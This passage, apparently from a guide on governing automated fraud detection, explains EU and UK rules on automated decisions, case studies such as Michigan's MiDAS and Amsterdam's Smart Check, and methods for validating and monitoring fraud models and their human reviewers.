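These rules may change. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would no longer treat automated decisions as prohibited with limited exceptions. Many governments apparently shared the concern. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a working paper from April, describes a compromise text that kept the prohibition but made the contract exception easier to use. Under that text, a firm could call an automated decision "necessary" even if a person could have made it.

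The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Talks on the final law can begin only when the European Parliament also has a position, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Until the two agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

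### The British rules since February 2026

Britain no longer generally prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An organisation may now make most such decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Human review can therefore happen after the decision, when it gives little protection to someone whose account is frozen on the day the rent is due.

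Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Another limit affects fraud detection directly. The Act created a new legal basis for using personal data, called "recognised legitimate interests". Wiggin's *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* explains that this basis covers detecting and preventing crime, and that organisations using it do not have to make the usual assessment of whether their interests outweigh those of the people concerned. But under Article 22B of the amended *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), an organisation that relies on this basis may not make a significant decision by automated means alone. A bank that wants to freeze accounts automatically therefore has to use another legal basis, which may require that assessment.

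The new text defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The text doesn't define meaningful involvement any further, but ministers can specify by regulation which kinds count. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance.

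### Which fraud models the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. The list treats fraud detection by banks differently from fraud detection by benefit agencies. It includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. It also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim them, with no such exception for fraud detection.

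A bank's card-fraud model is therefore not high-risk under this part of the list, while a model that leads an agency to stop someone's benefit very probably is. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but never those that profile people. A model that scores claimants for fraud normally does profile them, so an agency normally could not claim the exemption by arguing that its model only selects cases for staff to check. The difference in how the Act treats banks and agencies is hard to justify by harm alone, since a frozen bank account can leave someone without food as quickly as a stopped benefit can.

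Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires evidence that overseers correct errors.

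These duties do not apply yet. The Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported in May that the EU's legislators had agreed a new timetable for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the systems in Annex III have until 2 December 2027 to comply. Until then, European benefit claimants have to rely mainly on the GDPR and their own country's law.

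### What makes a review meaningful

European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, require a human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data, because a token gesture does not count as review. In practice, the reviewer also needs enough time, and the person affected needs a way to correct the reviewer's mistakes.

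Time is the easiest of these to check. If three people share 2,000 alerts in a seven-hour day, each alert gets about 38 seconds. The merchant's analysts spent about that long on an order and still missed half of the frauds. Nobody can read a benefit claimant's file and hear their side in 38 seconds, though that may be enough time to review a shopping order.

Reviewers need information the model did not have. A reviewer who sees only the inputs and the score can do little more than repeat the calculation, while one who phones the customer may learn that she has moved house. A reviewer's authority can also be merely nominal if disagreeing with the system takes much more effort than agreeing with it.

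How often reviewers overrule the system is a useful warning sign, but it has to be compared with the model's precision. Suppose reviewers uphold 98 of every 100 alerts. If 97 of the 100 are fraudulent, they may be reviewing well. If only 29 are (a precision of 29%, as in the first illustration), they are refusing at least 69 honest people. A more direct test is to give false high scores to some cases known to be honest, mix them in with real alerts, and count how many the reviewers clear. The test should not harm any real customer.

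### Michigan's unemployment system

The best-known failure of automated fraud detection is MiDAS, a system that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using in October 2013. It used fixed rules, not machine learning, to compare claimants' statements with employers' records. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit described the system in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a case brought by people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused of fraud.

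One rule spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter of the year. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost their job and truthfully reported no income for the other seven. The rule would assign them about $462 for each of the 13 weeks, so they would appear to have hidden income in every week of unemployment.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The claimant then had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, which the state could take from wages and tax refunds. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their money, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

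The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Findings that involved a person were wrong about half as often. This is some of the best evidence that human involvement helps, but it doesn't show how much. The agency did not divide the cases at random, so staff may have handled those with clearer evidence. "Some human involvement" could also mean that an employee handled only one step. A reversal means that the agency could not support the finding, which doesn't prove that the claimant was honest.

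Even so, a 44% error rate is unacceptable for accusations of fraud. The reviewers probably had too little information, because intent is hard to judge from two sets of records that disagree. No one reviewed the fully automated findings. In both groups, the right to appeal was of little use to people who did not know they had been accused.

In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement. Michigan law now forbids the agency to find fraud based solely on a computer-detected discrepancy and requires an employee to examine the facts first.

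The EU's AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not cover a system like MiDAS. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exclusion.

### Two banks and their fraud filters

In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued orders against two large banks whose automated filters had frozen customers' accounts. Both banks agreed to the orders in settlements, without admitting or denying the findings.

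During the pandemic, Bank of America issued the prepaid cards on which several states paid unemployment benefits. Federal law requires a bank to investigate when a cardholder reports a payment they did not make. The CFPB found that in autumn 2020 the bank replaced reasonable investigations with a filter that used a simple set of flags. If a report triggered a flag, the bank automatically froze the account, so people who reported theft could also lose access to the rest of their benefits. The filter was not a machine learning model. The CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined it $125 million.

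The bank had removed the investigation, the step that could have produced new information. A flag may be a good reason to look into a report, but it doesn't show whether the cardholder made the payment. Customers also had great difficulty getting their accounts unfrozen, so they had no working way to appeal either.

Wells Fargo used a filter to detect fraudulent deposits. According to the CFPB, the bank froze whole accounts when it suspected that a deposit was fraudulent, even when it could have taken steps that would not have harmed the customer. Customers could not use any of their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average. The order's description of the filter as automated and faulty doesn't show whether it used machine learning. The freezes were only one part of a $3.7 billion settlement that also covered car loans, mortgages and overdraft fees, so the total is a poor measure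 of what they cost.

The most important check missing in this case was a quick review after the freeze. Even if the filter had to act first, a person who looked at the account within hours could have limited the hold to the suspicious deposit. That would presumably have protected the bank from much of the loss and left the customer with money for food.

The CFPB ended many of its consent orders early in 2025, so these two may no longer be in force. Ending an order releases the bank from its continuing duties but doesn't withdraw the findings about what happened.

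### The British model for benefit advances

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses the Universal Credit model described earlier, a machine learning system, to check requests for advance payments. An advance is a loan to cover the wait for a new claimant's first payment, which is usually about five weeks. Caseworkers decide the requests that the model refers, mixed with randomly chosen ones, without seeing a score. This puts a person at the point in the process where most legal tests require one.

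This design reduces automation bias, but it can't make the model's choice of cases fair. In February 2024 DWP analysed the model for fairness, and the campaign group Public Law Project obtained the results through a freedom of information request. The Guardian's *Revealed: bias found in AI system used to detect UK benefits fraud* (2024) reported statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis did not cover race, sex or religion. DWP replied that the results raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, and pointed out that a person always makes the final decision.

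That reply misses part of the harm, because an honest applicant who is referred has to wait for the caseworker. In 2025, DWP reported a higher referral rate for non-UK nationals. Suppose, for illustration, that each group makes 10,000 requests, the model refers 500 from UK nationals and 1,000 from others, and staff refuse 30% of the referrals in both groups. Precision is equal, but 350 honest UK nationals have to wait, compared with 700 honest people in the other group.

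These figures alone don't prove that the model is unfair, since fraud might be twice as common in the second group. The randomly chosen requests could show whether it is. If staff refused 10% of them in both groups, each group would contain about 1,000 requests that deserved refusal. The model would be finding 15% of these among UK nationals and 30% among the others, a difference that the refusal rates wouldn't justify.

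In 2023 the National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, reported that DWP had only a limited ability to test for unfair effects on groups protected by equality law, partly because many claimants do not answer optional questions about themselves. Public Law Project has criticised DWP for using such tools first and fixing the harm later. The decision to retrain the model partly supports both sides, because testing found a fault, but only after the model had delayed people's payments.

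The caseworkers appear to have the authority and information they need to decide a request, but applicants have no way to challenge the referral. Caseworkers do not know whether the model or chance selected a request, so they can't tell the applicant. Hiding the reason makes the caseworker's decision more independent, but it also makes the delay harder to contest. If DWP told applicants the reason after the decision, it could keep that independence without making the delay harder to contest.

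### Whether human oversight protects bad systems

Ben Green, an American researcher on government technology, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibit decisions made only by a computer, some require that staff be free to overrule the computer, and others are meant to make the oversight meaningful through training or explanations. All of them rely on the assumption that people can spot the computer's mistakes, which he thinks the evidence contradicts.

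His second objection is political. If people can't correct a faulty algorithm, a rule that requires them to oversee it makes the algorithm look safe without making it so. An agency can then point to the caseworker to defend a system it should never have bought. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that caseworker instead of the managers who chose the system or the company that sold it. DWP's reply to the 2024 analysis comes close to the defence Green describes, although the department later published more results and changed the model.

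Green opposes leaving decisions to computers. He would require an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in tests. The public or its representatives could then examine the evidence and reject the plan.

One reply to Green is that people sometimes help. The hotline staff described earlier were less likely to follow wrong scores, and Michigan made far fewer wrong accusations when people were involved. Green could answer that the hotline staff had information the algorithm lacked, and that Michigan's employees were still wrong 44% of the time. Both sides seem right, so the dispute is mainly about how much evidence an agency should need before relying on its staff.

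Another reply is that people do more than correct errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that a person may also be there to give reasons, take responsibility or treat the affected person with respect. An applicant benefits from explaining her situation to someone even if the decision stays the same, but she can't do this if the reviewer never speaks to her. An organisation that wants human review for these purposes should say so and find another way to catch errors.

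Green's proposal could also lead a small agency to keep an older method that nobody has tested. A proper test of reviewers can take thousands of cases, as calculated earlier, and the agency may not have that many. At DUO, the Dutch student grants agency, the older method was a simple risk profile followed by manual selection, and it disproportionately picked students with a non-European migration background. A fair version of Green's test would therefore require the same evidence for the existing method as for the new one.

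## Approving the system and monitoring it in use

Before a fraud-detection system goes into use, someone has to approve the model, the thresholds, the fixed rules and the reviewers together. The results for the whole system can differ greatly from those in the model's test report.

In the first illustration, a model flagged 80 of 100 frauds and 198 of 9,900 honest payments. Suppose the system automatically refuses 40 of those frauds and 18 of the honest payments, and sends the other flagged payments to analysts. If they perform like the merchant's analysts who saw the score, they will refuse about 20 of the 40 frauds and 22 of the 180 honest payments they review.

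| | Flagged by the model | Refused by the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 80 | 60 |
| Honest payments | 198 | 40 |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| Precision | 29% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0.4% |

The analysts save 158 honest customers from a refusal but let 20 frauds through. That may be a good trade-off, but managers who approve this system should know that it stops 60% of frauds, not 80%.

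The statistical tests, the expert review and the explanations detect different faults, so a good result in one can't make up for a failure in another. A grade that averages them would hide such a failure. It is better to set a written minimum for each before anyone sees the results, since people tend to find reasons to accept a model they have already paid for. Approval can also be limited to certain uses. A model that isn't good enough to refuse payments may be good enough to decide who has to enter a code from their phone.

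### When the evidence conflicts

| Conflict | Likely explanation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Strong statistics, but an implausible input | Leakage, or a quirk of the data | Delay approval, find out when staff record the input, and retrain without it and anything that could replace it |
| Experts approve, but recall is weak | The experts judged what the model catches, not what it misses | Use the model only alongside existing controls, and sort the missed frauds by scheme |
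| Good averages, but one badly treated group | The group is too small to affect the average, or its labels are biased | Allow no automatic refusals until someone finds the cause, and collect more cases from the group |
| Accurate model, but reviewers add little | They see only what the model saw, or have too little time | Give them new information or more time, or narrow the review band |

Retraining the model without a disputed input often makes the first conflict easier to settle. If recall falls by only a fifth of a percentage point, the organisation can drop the input. If it falls by 20 points, the input is either the model's best evidence of fraud or a source of data leakage, and the developers have to find out which.

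Giving members of the badly treated group a different threshold may be unlawful. When Pombal and colleagues tried it with false labels, the gap between the groups still tended to widen. Finding the input that causes the errors takes longer but deals with the problem itself.

### American and British guidance for banks

The revised guidance that the Federal Reserve and two other American regulators issued on 17 April 2026, known as SR 26-2, divides validation into three parts:

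- Conceptual soundness concerns whether the model's design, data and assumptions make sense. If a model is too complex to judge from theory, validators can use explanations or compare it with other models.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

Effective challenge, the independent criticism described earlier, should continue from development through monitoring. A bank normally validates a model before using it, but if the need is urgent, it may use the model first, provided it limits that use or monitors the model more closely. During a new kind of attack, for example, a bank could let an unvalidated model hold payments but not refuse them.

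The amount of checking depends on the model's complexity, its purpose and how much the bank relies on it. Even a sound model can be risky if a bank misuses it, for instance by freezing accounts based on scores designed only to rank alerts.

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the general guidance from 2011, and SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, which has no separate replacement. SR 26-2 is shorter and less strict. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, the new guidance drops the detailed discussion of early-warning measures and of overrides, the cases where staff depart from a model's output. It also places less emphasis on separating validators from developers. Banks whose analysts review cases still have good reason to study overrides.

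The guidance also has large gaps. It is non-binding, and it is now mainly meant for banks with over $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion. FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a notice from one of the three regulators, says only that supervisors will not criticize a bank for non-compliance "alone". Regulators can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

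The guidance excludes simple fixed rules, generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). If a bank blocks some payments by rule, scores the rest with a classifier and has a language model write up the alerts, the guidance covers only the classifier. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

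A further gap is that the guidance defines model risk as possible "adverse financial consequences", apparently for the bank. A wrongful refusal that costs the bank little could therefore count as a small risk, even if it leaves the customer unable to pay the rent.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published SS1/23, its statement on model risk, in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying and grading models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the risk from a model with known weaknesses. It applies only to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, which excludes many smaller banks.

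SS1/23 is stricter than SR 26-2 in several ways. It makes independent validation a separate principle and has no exclusion for generative AI. Under SS1/23, each bank should also make a named senior manager responsible for model risk and consider similar controls for complex fixed rules that materially affect decisions. This suits fraud detection better, since fraud systems also use fixed rules to decide cases. Neither document covers merchants or benefit agencies, but these organizations could use the same methods.

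### Validating a vendor's model

Even when a vendor withholds details of its model, a bank that follows SR 26-2 should learn about the model's design and data, test its results and monitor it. Contract negotiations are the best time to ask for this, since the vendor has little reason to agree afterwards.

If a vendor has already processed the buyer's payments, its model may have learned from their outcomes, and testing it on last year's disputes could overstate how well it detects new fraud. The buyer should instead use the scores the vendor gave at the time, or cases from after the model's training ended. It is also useful to compare the vendor's model with a simple one trained on the buyer's own data. If the vendor's scores are hardly better, the buyer may prefer the simple model because it can inspect how that model works.

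Vendors also change their models. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, the payment processor replaced a combination of XGBoost and a neural network with a neural network alone in mid-2022. Training the new model takes less than two hours, so Stripe can try out changes much faster. If a merchant had tested the scores in early 2022, however carefully, its results would have applied only to the old model.

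To detect such changes, a buyer can send the vendor the same few hundred test cases every week. Small shifts in the scores are normal if the model uses recent activity elsewhere in the vendor's network, but a sudden jump suggests a new model or a fault. The contract should also require the vendor to announce major changes in advance.

Buyers of a fraud-detection system can test their own rules and thresholds on past payments before using them. When a merchant tests a rule, Stripe reports how many matching payments led to disputes or fraud warnings, how many the merchant refunded and how many have so far gone through without trouble. For a rule that allows payments, the report also counts those that Stripe would otherwise have blocked. As with any refused payment, the test can't show whether the blocked ones were honest.

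### Shadow running and staged launch

In shadow running, a new model scores live cases but its scores have no effect. This reveals faults that tests on stored data miss, such as an input that arrives too late or is missing on weekends. It also lets the organisation compare the new model directly with the current one. If the two disagree on 1,000 of 200,000 payments, analysts can review a random 100 of these without being told which model flagged each one.

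Shadow running doesn't show how the new system will change people's behaviour. Analysts don't see the new scores, thieves have no reason to adapt to them, and the current model still determines which payments produce outcomes. The organisation can learn about these effects only by using the new model for some real decisions.

A staged launch limits the harm if the new model makes bad decisions. The organisation might apply the model to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. It should assign each customer, rather than each payment, to the new or old model, because otherwise a thief whose payment the new model refuses can try again and may get the old one.

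The early stages can reveal only large faults. If 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, a stage covering 1% of 1,000,000 payments will contain about 20 frauds. If the model catches 16 of them, its recall is 80%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 92%. The 10% stage will contain about 200 frauds, which narrows the interval to between 74% and 85% for the same recall. Each stage also has to last long enough for the labels to mature, although a surge in complaints will show up within hours.

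### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare model called Smart Check unusually thoroughly and then decided not to use it. The model selected which applications for social assistance to investigate. The city's investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

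Smart Check used 15 inputs and was an Explainable Boosting Machine, the readable type of model described earlier. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. A score above 0.56 meant the application should be investigated. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the application deserved an investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. Staff also received training on automation bias.

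The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, which included benefit recipients and their representatives, advised the city to stop, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so checking everyone's data seemed disproportionate. The city removed some inputs in response but continued the project.

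For its first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a 2025 investigation, gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
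| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city used the second row to judge fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and on the false positive rate in the third row, they were 70% more likely. In the last row, Dutch applicants fared worse, because a flag was more often wrong for them. The same decisions can appear to disadvantage either group depending on the measure, so an organisation should choose its measure of fairness before it sees the results.

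The city then gave some past cases more weight than others in training to offset the bias by nationality. The gap on its chosen measure almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, it led to more investigations, and the share that proved justified barely changed. The bias had also reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others.

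The threshold was probably part of the problem. More than half of the training cases had deserved an investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of real applicants. If 7% was the true rate, then after correcting for this difference, a score of 0.56 meant about a 9% chance that an applicant deserved an investigation, so the city would have been investigating people who were very likely honest. A higher threshold could have fixed that, but it would not have explained why the bias changed direction.

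Chance may explain some of the change. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same ratio would be barely statistically significant (p = 0.03).

Accounts of the pilot conflict, including on whether the model could be compared with the old process. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, says the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports the model completely replaced the old process, so there was nothing to compare it with. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the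 city could have avoided much of the dispute by having caseworkers independently screen a random share of the applications.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model didn't discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to selection by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city had much better evidence about the model than about its caseworkers.

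The pilot served its purpose. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that discrimination can only really be determined after it has happened. If she is right, a small live trial that reports results for each group is necessary even after good tests, and the city was right to keep the pilot small.

The city also let outsiders check its work. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals. While running them, it found it could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test sets. An approval file should therefore include the code, the exact data split, the thresholds and the model version, so that others can repeat the tests years later.

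### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in the cases or in how fraud works that makes a model's past results a poor guide to its current ones. The organisation can see changes in the inputs and scores immediately, but if thieves start to behave more like honest customers, it may not find out until the labels arrive.

A common measure of a change in scores is the population stability index. It divides the scores into bands and compares the share of cases in each band now (a) with the share when the organisation approved the model (e):

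PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

By convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The illustration below uses three bands like the merchant's.

| Band | At approval | Now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 82% | 76% | 0.005 |
| Review | 15% | 19% | 0.009 |
| Automatic refusal | 3% | 5% | 0.010 |

The total is 0.024, which by the usual convention counts as stable. But automatic refusals have risen by two-thirds, an increase of 20,000 per million payments, and analysts have a quarter more work. An organisation should therefore also monitor the share of cases in each band directly, along with the share of missing values in each input.

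A change in the scores doesn't show whether the model has become worse, because refusals should rise during a real attack. Analysts can usually tell an attack from a worsening model by reading a few dozen of the newly refused payments.

Worse test results don't always mean that fraud has changed. Michael Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, gives an example in a 2018 talk (Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*). A year after a model began blocking payments, the team trained a new one with the same method and got much worse results. The main cause was that the old model had blocked much of the fraud, so those payments had no outcomes for the new model to learn from.

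### Releasing some refused payments

Stripe let through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked, then waited to see which ones cardholders disputed. This controlled release is the most direct solution to the problem of selective labels.

Suppose a system refuses 10,000 payments in a month. The organisation releases 200 of them at random, and 150 prove fraudulent. The estimated precision of the refusals is 150/200, or 75%, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) from 69% to 80%. About 2,500 of the 10,000 refused payments were therefore legitimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2,000 to 3,100.

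The same sample can also be used to estimate recall. If 3,000 frauds later come to light among the payments the system approved, there were about 7,500 + 3,000 = 10,500 frauds in total, and the system identified 71% of them. This estimate leaves out unreported frauds among the approved payments. Sampling payments below the threshold can help to find them.

Releasing every refused payment with the same probability is wasteful, because the highest-scoring ones are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the threshold and very few of those with the highest scores. Each released payment then represents the similar ones that the system refused, so its weight is 1 divided by its chance of release.

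In the illustration, suppose that 4,000 of the refused payments scored just above the threshold and 6,000 scored higher.

| Group | Refused | Released | Weight of each | Frauds found | Estimated frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 4,000 | 160 | 25 | 72 | 1,800 |
| Higher scores | 6,000 | 40 | 150 | 38 | 5,700 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | | 110 | 7,500 |

The estimated precision is again 75%, and the interval, from about 67% to 79%, is no wider than before. But the organisation has let through 110 frauds instead of 150. It has also learned that 55% of the refusals just above the threshold were wrong, compared with 5% of the others.

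Releasing too few high-scoring payments can make the estimates unstable. Stripe's estimates of precision and recall, which cover the past 90 days, at first fluctuated. If a system releases only one in 10,000 of its highest-scoring payments, each released payment counts as 10,000, so the estimate moves sharply when that payment enters or leaves the 90-day period.

The method requires a computer to make the random choice and record the probability before anyone knows the outcome. If analysts stop a released payment, its outcome will again be missing. A thief may try the same card ten times in a row, so Stripe's system has to release or block each checkout session as a whole. The results take weeks to mature, as with any label based on disputes. After that, the organisation can use the same released payments to test any number of new models and thresholds.

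A fraud-detection system needs controlled release even if its false positive rate is very low. Stripe says that its system wrongly blocks only 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Out of 1,000,000 payments, then, about 1,000 would be fraudulent, and the system would block about 1,000 legitimate ones. Even if it caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

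### The cost and ethics of letting fraud through

Manapat suggests treating the cost as a budget, for example $10,000 of deliberate fraud losses a month. With the merchant's cost weights and payments of $100 each, the 150 frauds in the uniform release would cost 150 × 3 × $100 = $45,000. Accepting the 50 honest customers would save 50 × 0.8 × $100 = $4,000, for a net cost of $41,000. Releasing mostly payments near the threshold would reduce the net cost to $25,800.

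Whether the information is worth that much depends on how the organisation uses it. Just above the threshold, 45% of the payments were fraudulent. The merchant's break-even point is a fraud rate of about 21%, so it should keep refusing these payments if it considers only its own costs. If a wrongful refusal did as much harm as a missed fraud, the break-even point would be 50%, and the merchant would do better to approve the payments or send them to analysts.

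The ethical objection is that the organisation knowingly lets thieves use other people's cards. The cardholder normally gets the money back, but has to notice the payment, report it and perhaps wait for a new card. This is hard to justify unless the organisation pays for the loss itself and, once it has confirmed the fraud, refunds the victim without waiting for a complaint. A processor should also not pass the cost to merchants who have not agreed to take part.

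Refusing everything also harms people. In the illustration, it turns away about 2,500 honest customers each month, and without a release nobody would know. A small, limited loss to the organisation seems better than this larger, unmeasured harm.

That argument depends on the loss being easy to repair. It doesn't justify releasing a transfer that may empty a pensioner's savings account, because the money may be unrecoverable. A bank can instead hold a random sample of such transfers and investigate them fully, including by calling the customer. A welfare agency can similarly give a random sample of refused claims a second, complete investigation. Neither method is as reliable as letting the payment through and seeing what happens, since a thief can lie on the phone and a frightened claimant may not reply.

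An organisation can also exclude very large payments from the release. The estimate then applies only to the smaller ones, and the organisation should say so when it reports the result.

### Monitoring the reviewers

Reviewers need monitoring as much as the model does, because their work can change with staffing, workload and habit. One way to monitor them is to mix planted test cases into their queue. These should include frauds with low scores as well as the honest cases with falsely high scores suggested earlier, so that supervisors can see whether analysts notice both kinds of model error.

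The share of frauds among the planted cases should be close to the share in the real queue. Too many frauds would change how much fraud analysts expect, which may have distorted the merchant's 2021 experiment. Analysts should know that test cases exist but not which ones they are. A copied case has no customer to phone, so this method tests how analysts read the records, not how they investigate.

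Results for one person are imprecise. An analyst who catches 10 of 20 planted frauds has a recall of 50%, with an interval from 30% to 70%. Supervisors can use a month of results to judge the whole team, but need much longer to judge an individual fairly.

The override rate is easier to interpret once the outcomes of the overridden cases are known. Suppose 30% of the cases in a high-scoring group are usually fraudulent, and analysts approve 400 cases from that group. If 40 of the 400 turn out to be fraudulent, the analysts are good at picking out honest customers, but if 120 do, they are doing no better than chance. A sudden fall in the override rate is also a warning, especially if the model's precision hasn't improved. The analysts may have started to trust the score too much, or may have too little time.

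Few appeals can mean that few decisions are wrong, or that people don't know they can appeal. Controlled release helps distinguish the two. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 people and a controlled release suggests that 250 of the refusals were wrong. If 20 people appeal and 15 win, the appeals have corrected only 6% of the mistakes. The 75% success rate also suggests that many people who did not appeal would have won.

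Organisations should also compare appeals between groups. If older customers are refused more often but appeal less, a report based on appeals alone would make them appear to have fewer problems than other customers.

### When to suspend the system

An organisation should decide in advance which results will stop the system, who can stop it and what will replace it. Otherwise, managers will have to argue about these questions during an emergency. The limits in this table are invented, and each organisation would have to set its own.

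| Warning sign | How soon it appears | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic refusals | Minutes | Twice the usual number for that hour | Stop automatic refusals and hold the payments for review |
| Missing values in an important input | Minutes | 5% of cases | Return to the previous model |
| Holds that expire before review | Hours | 10% of holds | Add analysts or narrow the review band |
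| Planted frauds caught by the team | Weeks | Below 40% | Reduce the workload and retrain staff |
| Precision of refusals, from controlled release | Months | Interval entirely below 60% | Raise the threshold or suspend refusals |
| False positive rate in one group | Months | Twice the rate for others, and unlikely to be chance | Suspend automatic actions until someone finds the cause |

Measures available within minutes can stop the system automatically, because staff can soon restart it if the alarm was false. Slower measures require judgement. An organisation that checks 20 of them every month, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, should expect about one false alarm a month. If every false alarm stopped the system, staff would soon learn to ignore alarms. One reasonable rule is to investigate after the first alarm and suspend the system after a second one on new data, unless the possible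 harm is too serious to wait for the second alarm.

The organisation should also test whatever will replace the system if it is suspended. Switching off automatic refusals could send thousands of payments to analysts who can handle only hundreds, while returning to an older model may bring back the faults that led the organisation to replace it. Running the old model in shadow mode after the launch keeps it ready for use and shows how well it still works. Before restarting a suspended system, the organisation should find the cause of the failure and repeat the test that the system failed, using cases not used in the repair.
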